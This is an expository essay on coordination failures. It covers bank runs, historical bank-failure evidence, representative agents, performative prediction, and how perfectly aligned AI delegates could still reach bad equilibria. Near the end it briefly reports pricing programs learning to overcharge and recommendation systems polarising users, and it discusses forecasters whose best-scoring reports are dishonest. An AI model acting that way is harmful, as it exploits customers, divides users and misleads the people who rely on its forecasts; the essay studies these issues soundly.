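If p is between 0.57 and 0.80, the run is still a panic, because each patient depositor would have waited if confident that the others would. But panics no longer happen at random, because the state of the bank determines what depositors expect of one another. Goldstein and Pauzner used this result to reconcile the view that runs follow bad economic news with the view that they are coordination failures.

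The threshold also depends on how much the bank promises to pay early. If it offers 1.05, depositors run when p is below 0.66. If it offers 1.28, a depositor at the threshold would expect 1.24 from withdrawing and at most 0.89 from waiting, so patient depositors run unless conditions are exceptionally good. Goldstein and Pauzner conclude that a bank should share less risk than Diamond and Dybvig's does, because a higher early payment makes runs more likely. But some risk sharing still leaves depositors better off than having no bank, as long as keeping the investment to the end is usually worthwhile.

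Kirman's contemporaries obtained a unique equilibrium by replacing many people with one consumer. A global game can have a unique equilibrium while still modelling many people, but this depends on their having private information. If they can all watch the same accurate indicator, such as the bank's share price, there can be two equilibria again.

### Coordination in the laboratory

Experimenters can observe which equilibrium people choose when nothing is wrong with the payoffs. *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports the experiments in which students' efforts collapsed in groups of 14 to 16. According to Crawford, some of the same students then played in pairs, with the same payoffs. Among those who kept the same partner, 90 per cent reached the highest effort within seven rounds, although they had just watched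 a large group fall to the lowest. When partners changed every round, efforts showed no clear trend. Crawford suggests that students with a fixed partner were also trying to influence what the partner would do later.

A related experiment made payoffs depend on the middle effort in a group of nine instead of the lowest. Students who all made the same choice earned as much as before, but one low choice no longer reduced everyone's earnings. With three minor exceptions, each group settled completely within ten rounds on the equilibrium determined by its middle effort in the first round. The groups neither collapsed nor climbed to the highest effort. Groups with the same payoffs ended up at different levels because they had started differently.

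Diamond's bank is more like this second game, because it can survive 31 unnecessary withdrawals, whereas one low effort could spoil a group's result in the first. The collapse of the large groups therefore exaggerates how fragile a bank should be. The experiment with the middle effort suggests that depositors who begin by trusting each other will probably continue to do so.

Rod Garratt and Todd Keister tested this more directly in a 2009 study in which people decided whether to leave money in an experimental bank or withdraw it. Runs were rare when players knew how many forced withdrawals to expect, but became frequent when that number was uncertain. Players were also more likely to withdraw if they had several opportunities to do so. The existence of a bad equilibrium was seldom enough to produce a run without uncertainty about forced withdrawals, which depositors at a real bank always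 face.

### Sound, weak and insolvent banks

At a real bank, that doubt usually comes with doubt about whether borrowers will repay. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Bank Failures*, use a simple model to distinguish runs that destroy a bank from runs on a bank that was going to fail anyway. Suppose a bank has lent out 90, holds 10 in cash, and owes 1 to each of 90 depositors. Its assets exceed its debts by 10, which is the owners' capital. If more than ten depositors want their money at once, the bank runs out of cash and a receiver takes over. Receivers are worse at collecting the loans than the bank was, so suppose the receiver gets a fifth less for them.

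| Value of loans at maturity, per 1 lent | Payment to each depositor if all wait | Payment to those still unpaid after a run |
|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.72 |

When the loans are worth 1.20, even depositors at the back of the queue will get all their money, so nobody has a reason to run. When the loans are worth 1.00, the bank can repay everyone if depositors wait, but a run would leave most of them with a loss. If keeping the account also has a small advantage, such as interest, this is an assurance game, and a run is a coordination failure.

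When the loans are worth 0.80, the bank is insolvent. A depositor who gets out first receives 1 instead of 0.91, and one who expects a run has even more reason to withdraw. Everyone therefore runs, and the receiver's losses reduce the average payment to 0.75. Depositors would have done better if they had all waited, but that is not an equilibrium, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

The boundaries between these cases are loan values of 0.89 and 1.11 per unit lent. Once the cash has gone, the bank still owes 80. Its loans of 90 cover that debt if each unit lent is worth at least 80/90, or 0.89. If a receiver would lose a fifth of the loans' value, each unit must be worth at least 80/72, or 1.11. A run can be self-fulfilling only between these boundaries. More capital lowers both. If the owners had put in 20 and the depositors 80, the boundaries would be 0.78 and 0.97.

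A queue outside the bank looks the same in the dilemma as in the assurance game, but the amount the receiver eventually recovers can help tell them apart. In this example, a bank that was only just solvent before the run pays 0.80 to the depositors who did not get their money out during it. If they get less than that, the bank was already insolvent.

### What the records of failed banks show

Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Failing Banks*, assembled the accounts of about 37,000 American banks from 1863 to 2024, of which more than 5,000 failed. The banks that failed had usually been deteriorating for years. Their bad loans grew, their capital shrank, and they relied more and more on expensive borrowing. A bank in the worst 5 per cent for both insolvency risk and reliance on such borrowing had a more than one-in-four chance of failing within three years.

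They used these signs in a model to predict failures. In the period before federal deposit insurance, given one bank that would fail within a year and one that would not, the model ranked the failing bank as riskier 86 per cent of the time. Runs were common then, and deposits at failing banks fell by an average of 13 per cent just before failure. Yet failures with runs were as predictable as failures without them. If depositors switched equilibria regardless of a bank's condition, past balance sheets would not predict which banks failed in runs.

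This is strong evidence against runs that happen at random, but it doesn't exclude every model with two equilibria. Depositors might panic more readily about weak banks, which would make self-fulfilling runs predictable too. The evidence also fits awkwardly with global games, because if published accounts show that a bank will probably fail, alert depositors should leave long before it does. Correia and colleagues infer that many depositors are "sleepy", paying little attention to their bank's condition. An insolvent bank can then stay open for some time, until a supervisor closes it or its depositors notice.

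The receivers' records help to separate weak but solvent banks from insolvent ones. Correia and colleagues report that when national (federally chartered) banks failed between 1865 and 1934, receivers collected enough on average to cover only 75 per cent of what the banks owed. At banks that had lost more than 7.5 per cent of their deposits just before failing, the figure was 72 per cent. If receivership destroyed no value, runs on solvent banks would account for 8 per cent of the failures. If it destroyed a fifth of the bank's value, they would account for 22 per cent. Both assumptions are meant to be extreme, so the true share probably lies between these two figures.

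Bank examiners at the time seldom blamed runs either. Of more than 2,000 failures for which they gave a cause, they attributed fewer than 20 to a run or a shortage of cash. They more often blamed losses, fraud or a poor local economy. Their judgements are less complete for the Great Depression, when panic may have mattered more. At its height, more banks failed than their earlier condition can explain. In Federal Reserve records from 1929 to 1933, shortage of cash plays a larger role than in most other periods, although asset losses remain the main source of trouble.

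The most famous example from the Depression, the failure of the Bank of United States in December 1930, is still disputed. Milton Friedman said that a run had destroyed a "perfectly good bank". Later historians pointed out that the bank had grown very fast, lent heavily on property while prices were falling, made loans to insiders and concealed its weakness. Examiners knew about the problems well before the run.

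### Runs that did not end in failure

Studies of failed banks can't show how often depositors ran on banks that survived. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, therefore used language models to search 372 million newspaper articles, and identified 3,984 runs on individual American banks between 1863 and 1934. The bank survived 2,074 of these runs. Newspapers reported no run in 8,431 of the 10,341 failures that the search found. Newspapers were more likely to cover large banks, so some runs on small ones are probably missing.

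Depositors ran most often on weak banks, but also on strong ones, especially after a fall in the stock market, a rise in local business failures or a run on another bank in the same city. Of the national banks in the weakest tenth that suffered a run, 59 per cent failed, while banks in the strongest tenth seldom failed after a run.

Unfounded fear did start bank runs, but it rarely made a sound bank fail. Newspapers attributed 53 runs on national banks to misinformation or confusion, and these are the closest recorded cases to Diamond's false newspaper story. About 11 per cent of these banks failed, a far smaller share than after other runs, and those that failed turned out to be weak or fraudulent.

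This contradicts the simplest version of Diamond and Dybvig's model, in which a run always destroys the bank. But the sound banks often survived because someone intervened during the run. Owners put in more capital, other banks lent cash, and some banks made a show of delivering money by the truckload. Others closed their doors until examiners had checked the books. In the model from *Bank Failures*, self-fulfilling runs are impossible if a bank can borrow the full value of its loans from other banks, because a receiver never has to sell those loans at a loss. The historical survival rates therefore come from banks with these defences, so we can't infer from them that a bank with no such help would have survived.

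Even at banks that survived a run, deposits and loans each fell by about 7 per cent of the bank's prior assets and stayed lower for more than four years. These declines were much larger at weak banks, and small and statistically insignificant at strong ones. In the surrounding cities, runs on weak banks reduced a measure of manufacturing activity by about 5 per cent, while runs based on misinformation had no significant effect.

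### Silicon Valley Bank

On 9 March 2023, depositors took more than $40 billion out of Silicon Valley Bank, and the bank expected them to ask for about $100 billion more the next day. Regulators closed the bank on the morning of 10 March. Most of the deposits were above the deposit insurance limit, so depositors had reason to care what other depositors were doing.

They also had reason to worry about the bank. Correia and colleagues point out that the banks that failed that month had suffered large losses on long-term securities, which pushed them towards insolvency. A study by Marco Cipriani, Thomas Eisenbach and Anna Kovner found runs on 22 banks during the same turmoil. Runs were more likely at banks with weak solvency or liquidity, which fits the idea that weakness brings on panic. They were also more likely at banks with a publicly traded share price, which fits the idea that people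 are more likely to run when they can see the same bad news as everyone else.

It is hard to say whether Silicon Valley Bank was weak or insolvent. Its securities would have paid in full if the bank could have held them to maturity, but to do that it needed depositors to keep their money there even though they could earn more elsewhere. The bank's value therefore depended partly on how long depositors would stay, and a run shortens that time. The speed of the withdrawals doesn't show which it was, because depositors would also rush to leave an insolvent bank.

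### How much of a run is self-fulfilling?

A few studies have tried to measure how much the fear of other people's withdrawals adds to the effect of bad news about a bank. Nikolaos Artavanis and colleagues, whose work Correia and colleagues summarise, examined individual Greek deposits after a shock to policy uncertainty that followed the country's debt crisis. They estimated that deteriorating fundamentals caused two-thirds of the withdrawals. The remaining third came from strategic complementarity, meaning that depositors left because they expected others to leave. Similarly, investors in American mutual funds react more strongly to poor performance when the fund's assets are hard to sell. In such funds, those who stay bear more of the cost of others' withdrawals.

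*Coordinating Business Cycles*, by Edouard Schaal and Mathieu Taschereau-Dumouchel, combines expectations and economic conditions in a similar way for a whole economy. Firms in the model gain more from producing at high capacity when other firms do too, because that raises demand for everyone's goods. The model uses a global game to determine which level of production firms choose. The economy recovers from a small shock, but a large one can push it into a long period of low production that continues after the shock has passed. With realistic numbers, the model reproduces several features of the American recession of 2007–2009 and the slow recovery that followed. A coordination failure could therefore have been responsible, though other models can also produce slow recoveries.

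If bank runs were entirely self-fulfilling, cash and reassurance would be enough to prevent the damage, and sometimes they do help. During the Depression, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta lent generously to troubled banks, while the St Louis Fed did not. Gary Richardson and William Troost found that fewer banks suspended business in Atlanta's territory, particularly in the panic of 1930, and that its economy recovered sooner. Evidently, a shortage of cash alone would have closed some of the banks in Atlanta's territory.

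But Matthew Baron, Emil Verner and Wei Xiong, who studied banking crises in 46 countries, found that lending and output also contracted severely in crises without a panic. Banks' losses did the damage in those crises, even though depositors stayed calm or governments kept them calm. Most bank failures are therefore poorly described as a bad equilibrium that exists only because people expect it. The evidence better supports the view that losses first make a bank vulnerable, and that depositors' fear of others withdrawing can then bring down some banks that would otherwise have survived.

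## When can one agent stand in for many, and can one agent have several equilibria?

Replacing the 100 depositors of Diamond's bank with one owner removes the possibility of a run. In other models the same replacement does little harm, and economists know fairly precisely when this is true. Some single agents also seem to face several equilibria, such as a person who can't rely on their future self, or a forecaster whose announcement changes the outcome. Any case against models with one decision-maker has to allow for both kinds of exception.

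### Markets that one maximiser can describe

If a market has no externalities, everyone takes prices as given, and people can trade everything they care about, its equilibrium is efficient, meaning that nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. If each extra unit of consumption is also worth less to a person than the one before, a planner who maximised a suitably weighted sum of everyone's payoffs would choose the same outcome. Macroeconomists rely on this equivalence. *The Evolution of Endogenous Business Cycles* (Farmer, 2012) explains that the standard "real business cycle" model, which attributes booms and recessions to changes in productivity, contains no prices. A single household decides how much to work, consume and invest, and an economist can add the wages that would lead a competitive market to the same result.

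Kirman accepts that this works but notes that the imaginary individual matches the economy only at the equilibrium the economist started from, and so can mispredict the effect of a new policy. The method also fails when the equilibrium is inefficient, as in a coordination failure, because this kind of planner would never choose an outcome when another would make everybody better off.

In 1953 W. M. Gorman showed that a single consumer can match total demand at all prices and for every division of income only if an extra pound has the same effect on spending whoever receives it. Suppose Ann spends £20 plus 30 per cent of her income on food, and Bob spends £50 plus 30 per cent of his. Together they spend £70 plus 30 per cent of their joint income, however they divide it. If Bob instead spends £50 plus 10 per cent of his income, moving £100 from him to Ann raises their total food spending by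 £20. A single consumer can't match this change, because their joint income stays the same.

Macroeconomists usually start from preferences instead of demand. They give the representative agent some degree of patience or dislike of risk, and hope that it stands for a population whose members differ in that degree. Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, proved that when people consume separately, this works only if each person's utility is linear in what they consume, which would mean that nobody dislikes risk.

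Even when people share a single reward, blending their preferences can produce an agent that becomes bolder as the stakes rise, although none of those people does. Relative risk aversion measures how much a person dislikes a gamble over a given percentage of what they have, and many models assume that it is the same at every level of wealth. Suppose two people have constant relative risk aversions of 0.2 and 0.8, and their utilities get equal weight. By Jackson and Yariv's formula, the blended agent's relative risk aversion is 0.5 when the reward is 1 and about 0.24 when it is 100.

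An, Chang and Kim (2008), in *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?*, found a similar distortion in a simulated economy whose households differ, cannot fully insure themselves, and cannot vary their hours of work smoothly. To reproduce that economy's totals, a single household would need preferences that kept changing, or preferences under which extra consumption or leisure did not become steadily less valuable. Economists often get the same results when they fit a single-household model to American data.

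None of these aggregation problems implies a coordination failure, since a market can break Gorman's conditions and still have a single, efficient equilibrium.

One maximiser can also be a good model of a team whose members share a payoff and can talk. Sharing the payoff was not enough for the students who chose efforts from 1 to 7, because a student who raised their effort alone wasted it. If they could talk first, they would all want the same plan, and nobody would gain by misleading the others or breaking the agreement. Talk is less reliable when payoffs are separate. If two hunters compete for the same hares, one who intends to hunt hare wants the other to hunt stag, so his promise to hunt stag proves little.

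### A maximiser whose objective is nobody's welfare

In some games, one maximiser can represent players who want different things. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley set out the theory of these games, called potential games, in 1996. Each has a potential, a single function that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff when any one player alone changes action.

Skyrms's stag hunt is a potential game. We can assign a potential of 1 to the outcome in which both men hunt stag. If one man switches to hare, his payoff falls from 4 to 3, so the potential falls to 0. If the other man then also switches to hare, his payoff rises from 0 to 3, so the potential rises to 3. The result is the same whichever man switches first.

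| Choices | Payoffs | Potential |
|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag | 4, 4 | 1 |
| One hunts stag, the other hare | 0, 3 | 0 |
| Both hunt hare | 3, 3 | 3 |

An outcome is an equilibrium if no player can raise the potential by changing only their own action. This is true when both hunt stag and when both hunt hare. But a single agent who maximises the potential compares whole outcomes, and so chooses hare for both hunters, even though both would prefer to hunt stag together. An economist who inferred the hunters' preferences from this agent's choice would wrongly conclude that they prefer hare.

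The potential is a poor measure of welfare because it omits how each player's action affects the others. When the first man leaves the stag, his partner loses 4, which the potential doesn't include. It can still help to predict behaviour. If hunting hare pays h instead of 3, the potential is 4 − h when both hunt stag and h when both hunt hare. It is therefore highest at stag when h is below 2. Under the same condition, a hunter should choose stag if he thinks the other man is equally likely to hunt either.

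A prisoner's dilemma can have a potential too. For the two tired rowers, the potential is 0 when both row, 1 when one rows and 2 when both rest, while their combined payoffs are 6, 5 and 4. A single agent maximising this potential would reproduce their behaviour exactly while appearing to prefer the outcome with the lowest combined payoff. One maximiser can represent either this dilemma or the stag hunt and still preserve the difference between them, because the potential has one peak in the dilemma and two in the stag hunt.

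In the search for trading partners, the potential is −e²(1 − e)²/2 when everyone makes effort e. It is zero both when nobody searches (e = 0) and when everyone searches as hard as possible (e = 1). A maximiser of the potential would be indifferent between these outcomes, although each trader gets 0 in the first and 1/2 in the second.

### Identical people with several equilibria

Kirman's criticism of the representative agent applies even when people are almost identical, because their economy can still have many equilibria. Kirman and Koch proved in 1986 that consumers with the same tastes and nearly the same incomes can produce almost any pattern of total demand. Differences between people can even make the equilibrium unique. Werner Hildenbrand showed that a market has a unique and stable equilibrium if each higher income class contains fewer people than the one below. Jean-Michel Grandmont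 obtained a similar result for people with widely spread tastes.

Those results concern markets in which people affect each other only through prices, where every equilibrium is efficient. With external effects, identical people can also have equilibria that depend on their expectations, even in what economists call a representative-agent model. Benhabib and Farmer (1994), in *Indeterminacy and Increasing Returns*, built the best-known example by adding external effects to a model much like the real business cycle model.

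In one version of the model, a firm produces more when other firms use more labour and capital. Each firm takes this benefit as given because it is too small to affect the average amount of labour and capital that firms use. If one firm alone doubles its labour and capital, its output doubles, but if all firms do so at once, output more than doubles.

Suppose that when everyone works 1 per cent more, with the same amount of capital, total output rises by s per cent. Output per hour then changes by s − 1 per cent, and so does the wage that firms can pay. People also want a higher wage for working longer. For a given level of consumption, the wage they require rises by γ per cent when they work 1 per cent more. There are many equilibria if

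s > 1 + γ.

When this holds, the extra work raises the wage firms offer by more than it raises the wage people require. If γ is 0.25, s must be above 1.25, so doubling everyone's hours with the same machines would multiply output by more than 2.38.

In a follow-up article, *Indeterminacy and Sector-Specific Externalities*, Benhabib and Farmer (1995) explain how an investment boom can then be self-fulfilling. Families expect a high return and invest more. The extra capital draws people into work, the external effects make everyone more productive, and the return is as high as the families expected. Without increasing returns, the extra capital would lower the return below what they expected.

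The economy can follow any of a continuum of paths from the same starting point, and people's beliefs determine which one it takes. The paths differ in first-period work, consumption and output, but they all lead to the same long-run state, and Farmer concludes that the fluctuations do people little harm. Having more than one self-fulfilling path is therefore not enough to show that an economy has a serious coordination failure.

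Farmer argues that later models can explain lasting unemployment. In a version by Dmitry Plotnikov, one household represents all households, but each firm takes as given how many workers a recruiter can hire. That number depends on how many recruiters the other firms employ. The economy can settle at many levels of employment, depending on what households initially believe about their long-run income.

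Some early estimates of external effects were as large as the 1994 model requires, but later ones were smaller. Benhabib and Farmer responded with a model that has separate external effects for consumer goods and investment goods. Moving workers between the two sectors can then support several equilibria with much smaller increasing returns. Several equilibria are therefore possible in theory, but it doesn't follow that beliefs caused any particular recession.

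These models can have several equilibria because each family or firm takes the average as given, as the players do in Cooper and John's model. Economists also use "representative agent" for a single optimiser who sets everyone's choices, and only that kind of model removes the externality and the possibility of coordination failure.

### One person with many selves

A person whose preferences change over time can face a coordination problem alone. Suppose a woman gains 3 units of pleasure from staying up late and loses 4 units to tiredness the next day. She values each day 10 per cent less than the day before and also halves the value of everything after today.

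Tonight, she counts the pleasure of staying up as 3 and tomorrow's tiredness as 0.5 × 0.9 × 4, or 1.8, so staying up gains her 1.2. But she doesn't want to stay up on later nights, because she halves both their pleasure and their tiredness, and the tiredness outweighs the pleasure. Staying up every later night is worth −2.7 to her. She would most like to stay up tonight and go to bed early ever after, which is worth 1.2. Never staying up is worth 0, and always staying up is worth −1.5.

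If she expects to stay up every later night whatever she does now, she gains by staying up tonight. Each later self reasons the same way, so always staying up is an equilibrium. If she instead expects to go to bed early as long as she has never lapsed, but to stay up every night after a single lapse, then going to bed tonight gives her 0 and staying up gives her −1.5, so she goes to bed. This is also an equilibrium, and all her selves prefer it, so she can be in a coordination failure with her later selves.

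She can have more than one equilibrium only because her selves conflict and there is no known last night. If she stopped halving the future, staying up late tonight would be worth 3 − 3.6, or −0.6, and she would go to bed early whatever she expected. If there were a known last night, she would stay up on it whatever she had done the night before. She would therefore have no reason to go to bed early on the night before either, and the same reasoning works back to the first night, leaving only the bad equilibrium.

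Krusell and Smith (1999), in *Consumption-Savings Decisions with Quasi-Geometric Discounting*, studied how a person with preferences of this form saves. They got a definite answer when the person's life had a known end. When it did not, they could not rule out that two identical people in the same situation would save different amounts. This was surprising because they had allowed each self to respond only to current wealth, which excluded rules that depend on past lapses.

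Krusell and Smith's equilibria use savings rules that rise in steps. If today's self saves slightly less than a step requires, the next self drops back a whole step. The next self is indifferent between the two steps, but today's self strictly prefers the higher one because it gives more weight to the more distant future than the next self will. Today's self therefore has a reason to save just enough to reach the higher step. Krusell and Smith constructed a continuum of such rules for a limited range of wealth.

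Werning and Cao (2017) showed that these constructions are not equilibria of the intended kind in the standard model. *Saving and Dissaving with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Cao and Werning, 2018) gives conditions under which the person either saves at all levels of wealth in every equilibrium or runs wealth down in every equilibrium, depending on the interest rate and how impatient the person is. Cao and Werning still found several equilibria in some cases. The 2017 correction removes the best-known saving example, but it doesn't affect the late-nights example, because that one allows the woman to respond to her past behaviour.

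She is one person but not a single optimiser, because tonight's self doesn't control the later bedtimes and ranks them differently from the selves who do. If she could commit tonight to every bedtime, she would choose the plan worth 1.2, and there would be no game between her selves.

### Forecasts that come true because somebody made them

A bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. They distinguish two goals for a forecaster. A stable forecast has the lowest error given the outcomes it brings about. An optimal forecast has the lowest error when the forecaster also accounts for how each alternative would change the outcomes.

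The stable forecast and the forecast with the lowest average squared error can differ even when there is only one stable forecast. In one version of the coin example, the chance of heads is 0.70 plus a tenth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 0.50. A forecast of about 0.722 is stable because it makes the chance of heads 0.722. But a forecaster who wants the lowest average squared error should announce 0.75, even though the chance of heads is then only 0.725. This forecast is slightly wrong, but it lowers the average error by making the coin more predictable.

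Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, point out that stable forecasts can be far from optimal for the forecaster. Conversely, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) showed in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that the forecast with the best expected score is usually dishonest. They found that, if the forecast's influence is limited, some scoring rules make the best report as close to honest as one likes for events with two possible outcomes, but no scoring rule can do this for events with more than two.

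Developers often retrain their model on the latest data when outcomes change. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining leads to a unique stable forecast if outcomes respond weakly enough to the forecast and the measure of error is suitably curved. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes in a survey of the field that there can be several stable forecasts when outcomes respond more strongly.

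Suppose that when a newspaper forecasts that a share p of a bank's depositors will withdraw, the share who then withdraw is 3p² − 2p³, the same curve as the traders' best response. Forecasts of 0, 1/2 and 1 are accurate. If the newspaper always publishes the share that withdrew last time, its forecasts converge to 0 when the first is below 1/2. When the first is above 1/2, they converge to 1, so the newspaper could cause a run on the bank and end up with an accurate forecast.

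A forecaster who knows the curve can avoid this by comparing the outcomes of all possible forecasts. But accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer 0 to 1, because both are exactly right. Scoring the predictions for each depositor separately would rule out 1/2, which is no better than tossing a coin, but would still leave 0 and 1 tied. The forecaster has a reason to announce 0 only if it also cares about the depositors.

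The survey compares performative prediction to a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and allows for the follower's response. Retraining loses the leader's advantage, because each new forecast takes the latest withdrawals as given even though the next forecast will change them. The curve also represents many decision-makers, since it summarises what all the depositors do.

### A more exact claim

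The examples of the late nights and the self-fulfilling forecasts show that one agent can have several equilibria. But a model cannot contain a coordination failure if one decision-maker sets all the choices together, compares whole outcomes using one objective, and accounts for everything the choices change. The woman who stays up late doesn't meet the first two conditions, and a forecaster who relies on retraining doesn't meet the third. Benhabib and Farmer's model doesn't meet the first, because each family controls only its own choices.

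One can check the claim's conditions before looking for equilibria, so finding extra decision-makers in every apparent counterexample doesn't make it impossible to refute. In the woman's case, the conditions are whether she can fix her later bedtimes and whether she halves the weight she puts on the future. Changing either one removes her coordination problem without changing the number of people. The claim follows almost directly from the definition of a coordination failure, but it is still useful for identifying what to look for in a model, which is what each decision-maker takes as given.

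A person with consistent preferences who makes choices one at a time can avoid coordination failures, as long as each later self knows what the earlier ones did. Suppose one person makes the first hunter's choice on Monday and the second hunter's on Tuesday, and wants the largest combined payoff. If she chose stag on Monday and remembers it, she chooses stag again on Tuesday, because that gives a total of 8 instead of 3. Knowing this, she chooses stag on Monday. If she can't remember Monday's choice, hunting hare on both days is also an equilibrium, because a self who expects the other to choose hare gets a total of 6 by also choosing hare and only 3 by choosing stag. Copies of one AI model can be in the same position if they share a goal but can't see one another's choices.

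## If every AI system served its operator perfectly, what would remain unsolved?

Suppose researchers had solved single-principal alignment, so that every AI system did exactly what its operator wanted and did it well. Each depositor at Diamond's bank could then let an AI assistant decide whether to withdraw. If the assistants expected a run, they would all withdraw at once, as their depositors would want, and the bank would fail as before, but faster.

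### What single-principal methods assume

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models alignment as a game between one human and one robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the human's preferences, but only the human knows them. Because the reward is shared, the human has a reason to teach the robot those preferences, and the robot has a reason to learn them.

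In one of their examples, the human first makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52. If she ignores the robot, she makes two paperclips. The robot infers that she likes paperclips and makes 90 more, for a total reward of about 48. If she instead makes one of each, to show that she is almost indifferent, the robot makes 50 of each and the total is 51.

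Teaching of this kind works only if both players use the same code, and more than one code is possible. Suppose the robot takes two staples as a request for paperclips, and two paperclips as a request for staples. A human who values only paperclips then does best to make two staples, and ends up with 90 paperclips. She would get 92 if two paperclips meant a request for paperclips, but neither player can gain by switching codes alone. A coordination failure can therefore occur even between one person and a robot entirely devoted to her.

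Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that one can find the best pair of policies for a human and a robot by solving a problem with a single decision-maker, a coordinator who sets both policies in advance. This coordinator would choose the natural code. The researchers note that a real human and robot would still have to coordinate, and they leave that problem to later work, along with the case of a robot that serves several people with competing objectives.

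Chatbot developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and the developers train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer, then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If 60 raters like blunt advice and 40 like gentle advice, a single score for each answer can record that blunt advice is more popular, but not that two groups want different things. Trivedi and colleagues describe this as an implicit voting rule. They also object that developers usually freeze the reward model, so it doesn't respond to the chatbot as people would.

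Reinforcement learning usually represents the world as a Markov decision process, in which an agent in state s takes action a, receives a reward, and moves to a new state s′ with fixed probability P(s′|s, a). *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Littman, 1994) calls this view "solipsistic" because it can include other agents only as parts of the environment with fixed behaviour. In a Markov game, the next state depends on all agents' actions, and each agent has its own reward.

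One can turn a Markov game into a decision process for agent i by averaging over what the others do:

Pᵢ(s′|s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ|s) · P(s′|s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

Here π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ|s) is the probability that the others take actions a₋ᵢ in state s, and the sum is over all the actions they might take. The result is exact as long as their behavior doesn't change.

Suppose a developer builds such a model for a patient depositor from records of a quiet year. Waiting pays 1.81 and withdrawing pays 1.28, so the assistant waits. In a model built from records of a run, waiting pays nothing, so the assistant withdraws. Each choice is correct for its model, because each equilibrium of the bank game has become the best policy in a separate decision process. Neither process includes the other equilibrium, so a better algorithm for solving either one would not reveal that a better or worse equilibrium exists.

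Trivedi and colleagues argue that a superintelligence built on these assumptions is unlikely to be cooperative. They define cooperation as the process through which a society selects good equilibria and avoids bad ones. The equilibrium selection risk of deploying a system is the welfare of the equilibrium a group was heading for before deployment, minus the welfare of the one it heads for afterwards. In the search for trading partners, an average effort of 0.55 will rise to 1. If AI assistants lowered the average to 0.45, each trader's payoff would first drop from 0.16 to 0.09. Effort would then fall to zero, leaving each trader with nothing instead of 1/2. The selection risk is therefore 1/2 per trader, far more than the immediate loss of 0.07.

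They also argue that optimising against past data can undermine itself, because other people and systems adapt to whatever exploits them. Their proof assumes that these adaptations hurt the system that provoked them. That is reasonable for a trading program that profits from other investors' habits, but a trader who searches harder may prompt others to search harder too, which helps the first trader. Many of their examples also don't depend on a second equilibrium. Recommendation systems that polarise their users and pricing programs that learn to overcharge harm others whether or not a better equilibrium exists.

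Trivedi and colleagues argue that even a highly capable AI could not solve coordination problems just by predicting how everyone would adapt, because no past data can cover the deployment of something new, people respond to predictions about them, and an AI that imposed its solution on everyone would lack legitimacy. A simpler reason is that predicting what others will do doesn't give control over them. A depositor who forecasts a bank run perfectly still controls only one account, so the best use of the forecast is to withdraw early.

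### Replacing every player with a perfect delegate

The general argument is short. Let each player i have a set of available actions Aᵢ and a payoff uᵢ. A combination of actions a* is an equilibrium if

uᵢ(a*) ≥ uᵢ(aᵢ, a*₋ᵢ)

for every player i and every action aᵢ in Aᵢ, where a*₋ᵢ means that everyone else keeps to a*. Now replace each player with a delegate that has the same payoff and the same available actions. The condition involves only payoffs and actions, and neither has changed. Every equilibrium of the original game is therefore an equilibrium of the delegates' game, and there are no others.

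If every AI system served its operator perfectly, the two tired rowers would still rest, and the men with one oar each would still have both a good equilibrium and a bad one. The proof doesn't show which of the two the delegates would reach. They might be better than people at finding the good one, or more cautious and worse at it.

People who cooperate in prisoner's dilemma experiments may do so because they care about the other player. In that case their true payoffs include that concern, and a perfect delegate would act on it. But if they cooperate from habit or confusion, perfect delegates would defect, and everyone would be worse off.

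Economists studied a similar question before it arose for AI. In *Game-Playing Agents*, Katz (1991) asked whether a principal can gain by giving an agent a contract that the other players can't see. He argued that the equilibrium outcomes are the same as without agents if the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort, and if everyone knows that some contract solves the usual problems of employing an agent.

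A delegate may also be able to do less than its principal. The principals then play a game in which each chooses what to tell its delegate. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) proves that this is the original game without the strategies that no instruction could make the delegate carry out. Removing strategies can leave the principals better off. If neither tired rower's delegate were able to rest, both delegates would row and each man would get 3 instead of 2. But each man would rather have a delegate that can rest, so somebody else would have to impose the restriction.

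Some evidence suggests that losing flexibility helps in practice. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes experiments in which people chose an artificial delegate before the game began. Delegation seemed to work as a commitment because participants could no longer change course mid-game, which limited their emotional reactions to what others did.

### New actions for AI delegates

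The proof assumes that delegates can take the same actions as the people they replace, but AI delegates may be able to take more. Thomas Schelling pointed out in the 1950s that someone who sends a delegate with irreversible instructions has made a commitment. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* traces the later research, which found that players who use delegates in a one-off game can sustain outcomes they could not sustain on their own. This generally works only if the other players can see the instructions, which may be easier when the delegate is a program.

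*Observable Strategies, Commitments, and Contracts* describes a widespread intuition that players who could read each other's strategies could cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Each would cooperate if the other was also a conditional cooperator. This risks circularity, because each strategy depends on what the other one does. One way to avoid it is a program that compares texts, rowing if the other man's program is identical to its own and resting otherwise. Suppose each tired rower submits either this matching program or one that always rests.

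| Programs for the tired rowers | Other submits the matching program | Other submits "always rest" |
|---|---|---|
| You submit the matching program | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| You submit "always rest" | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

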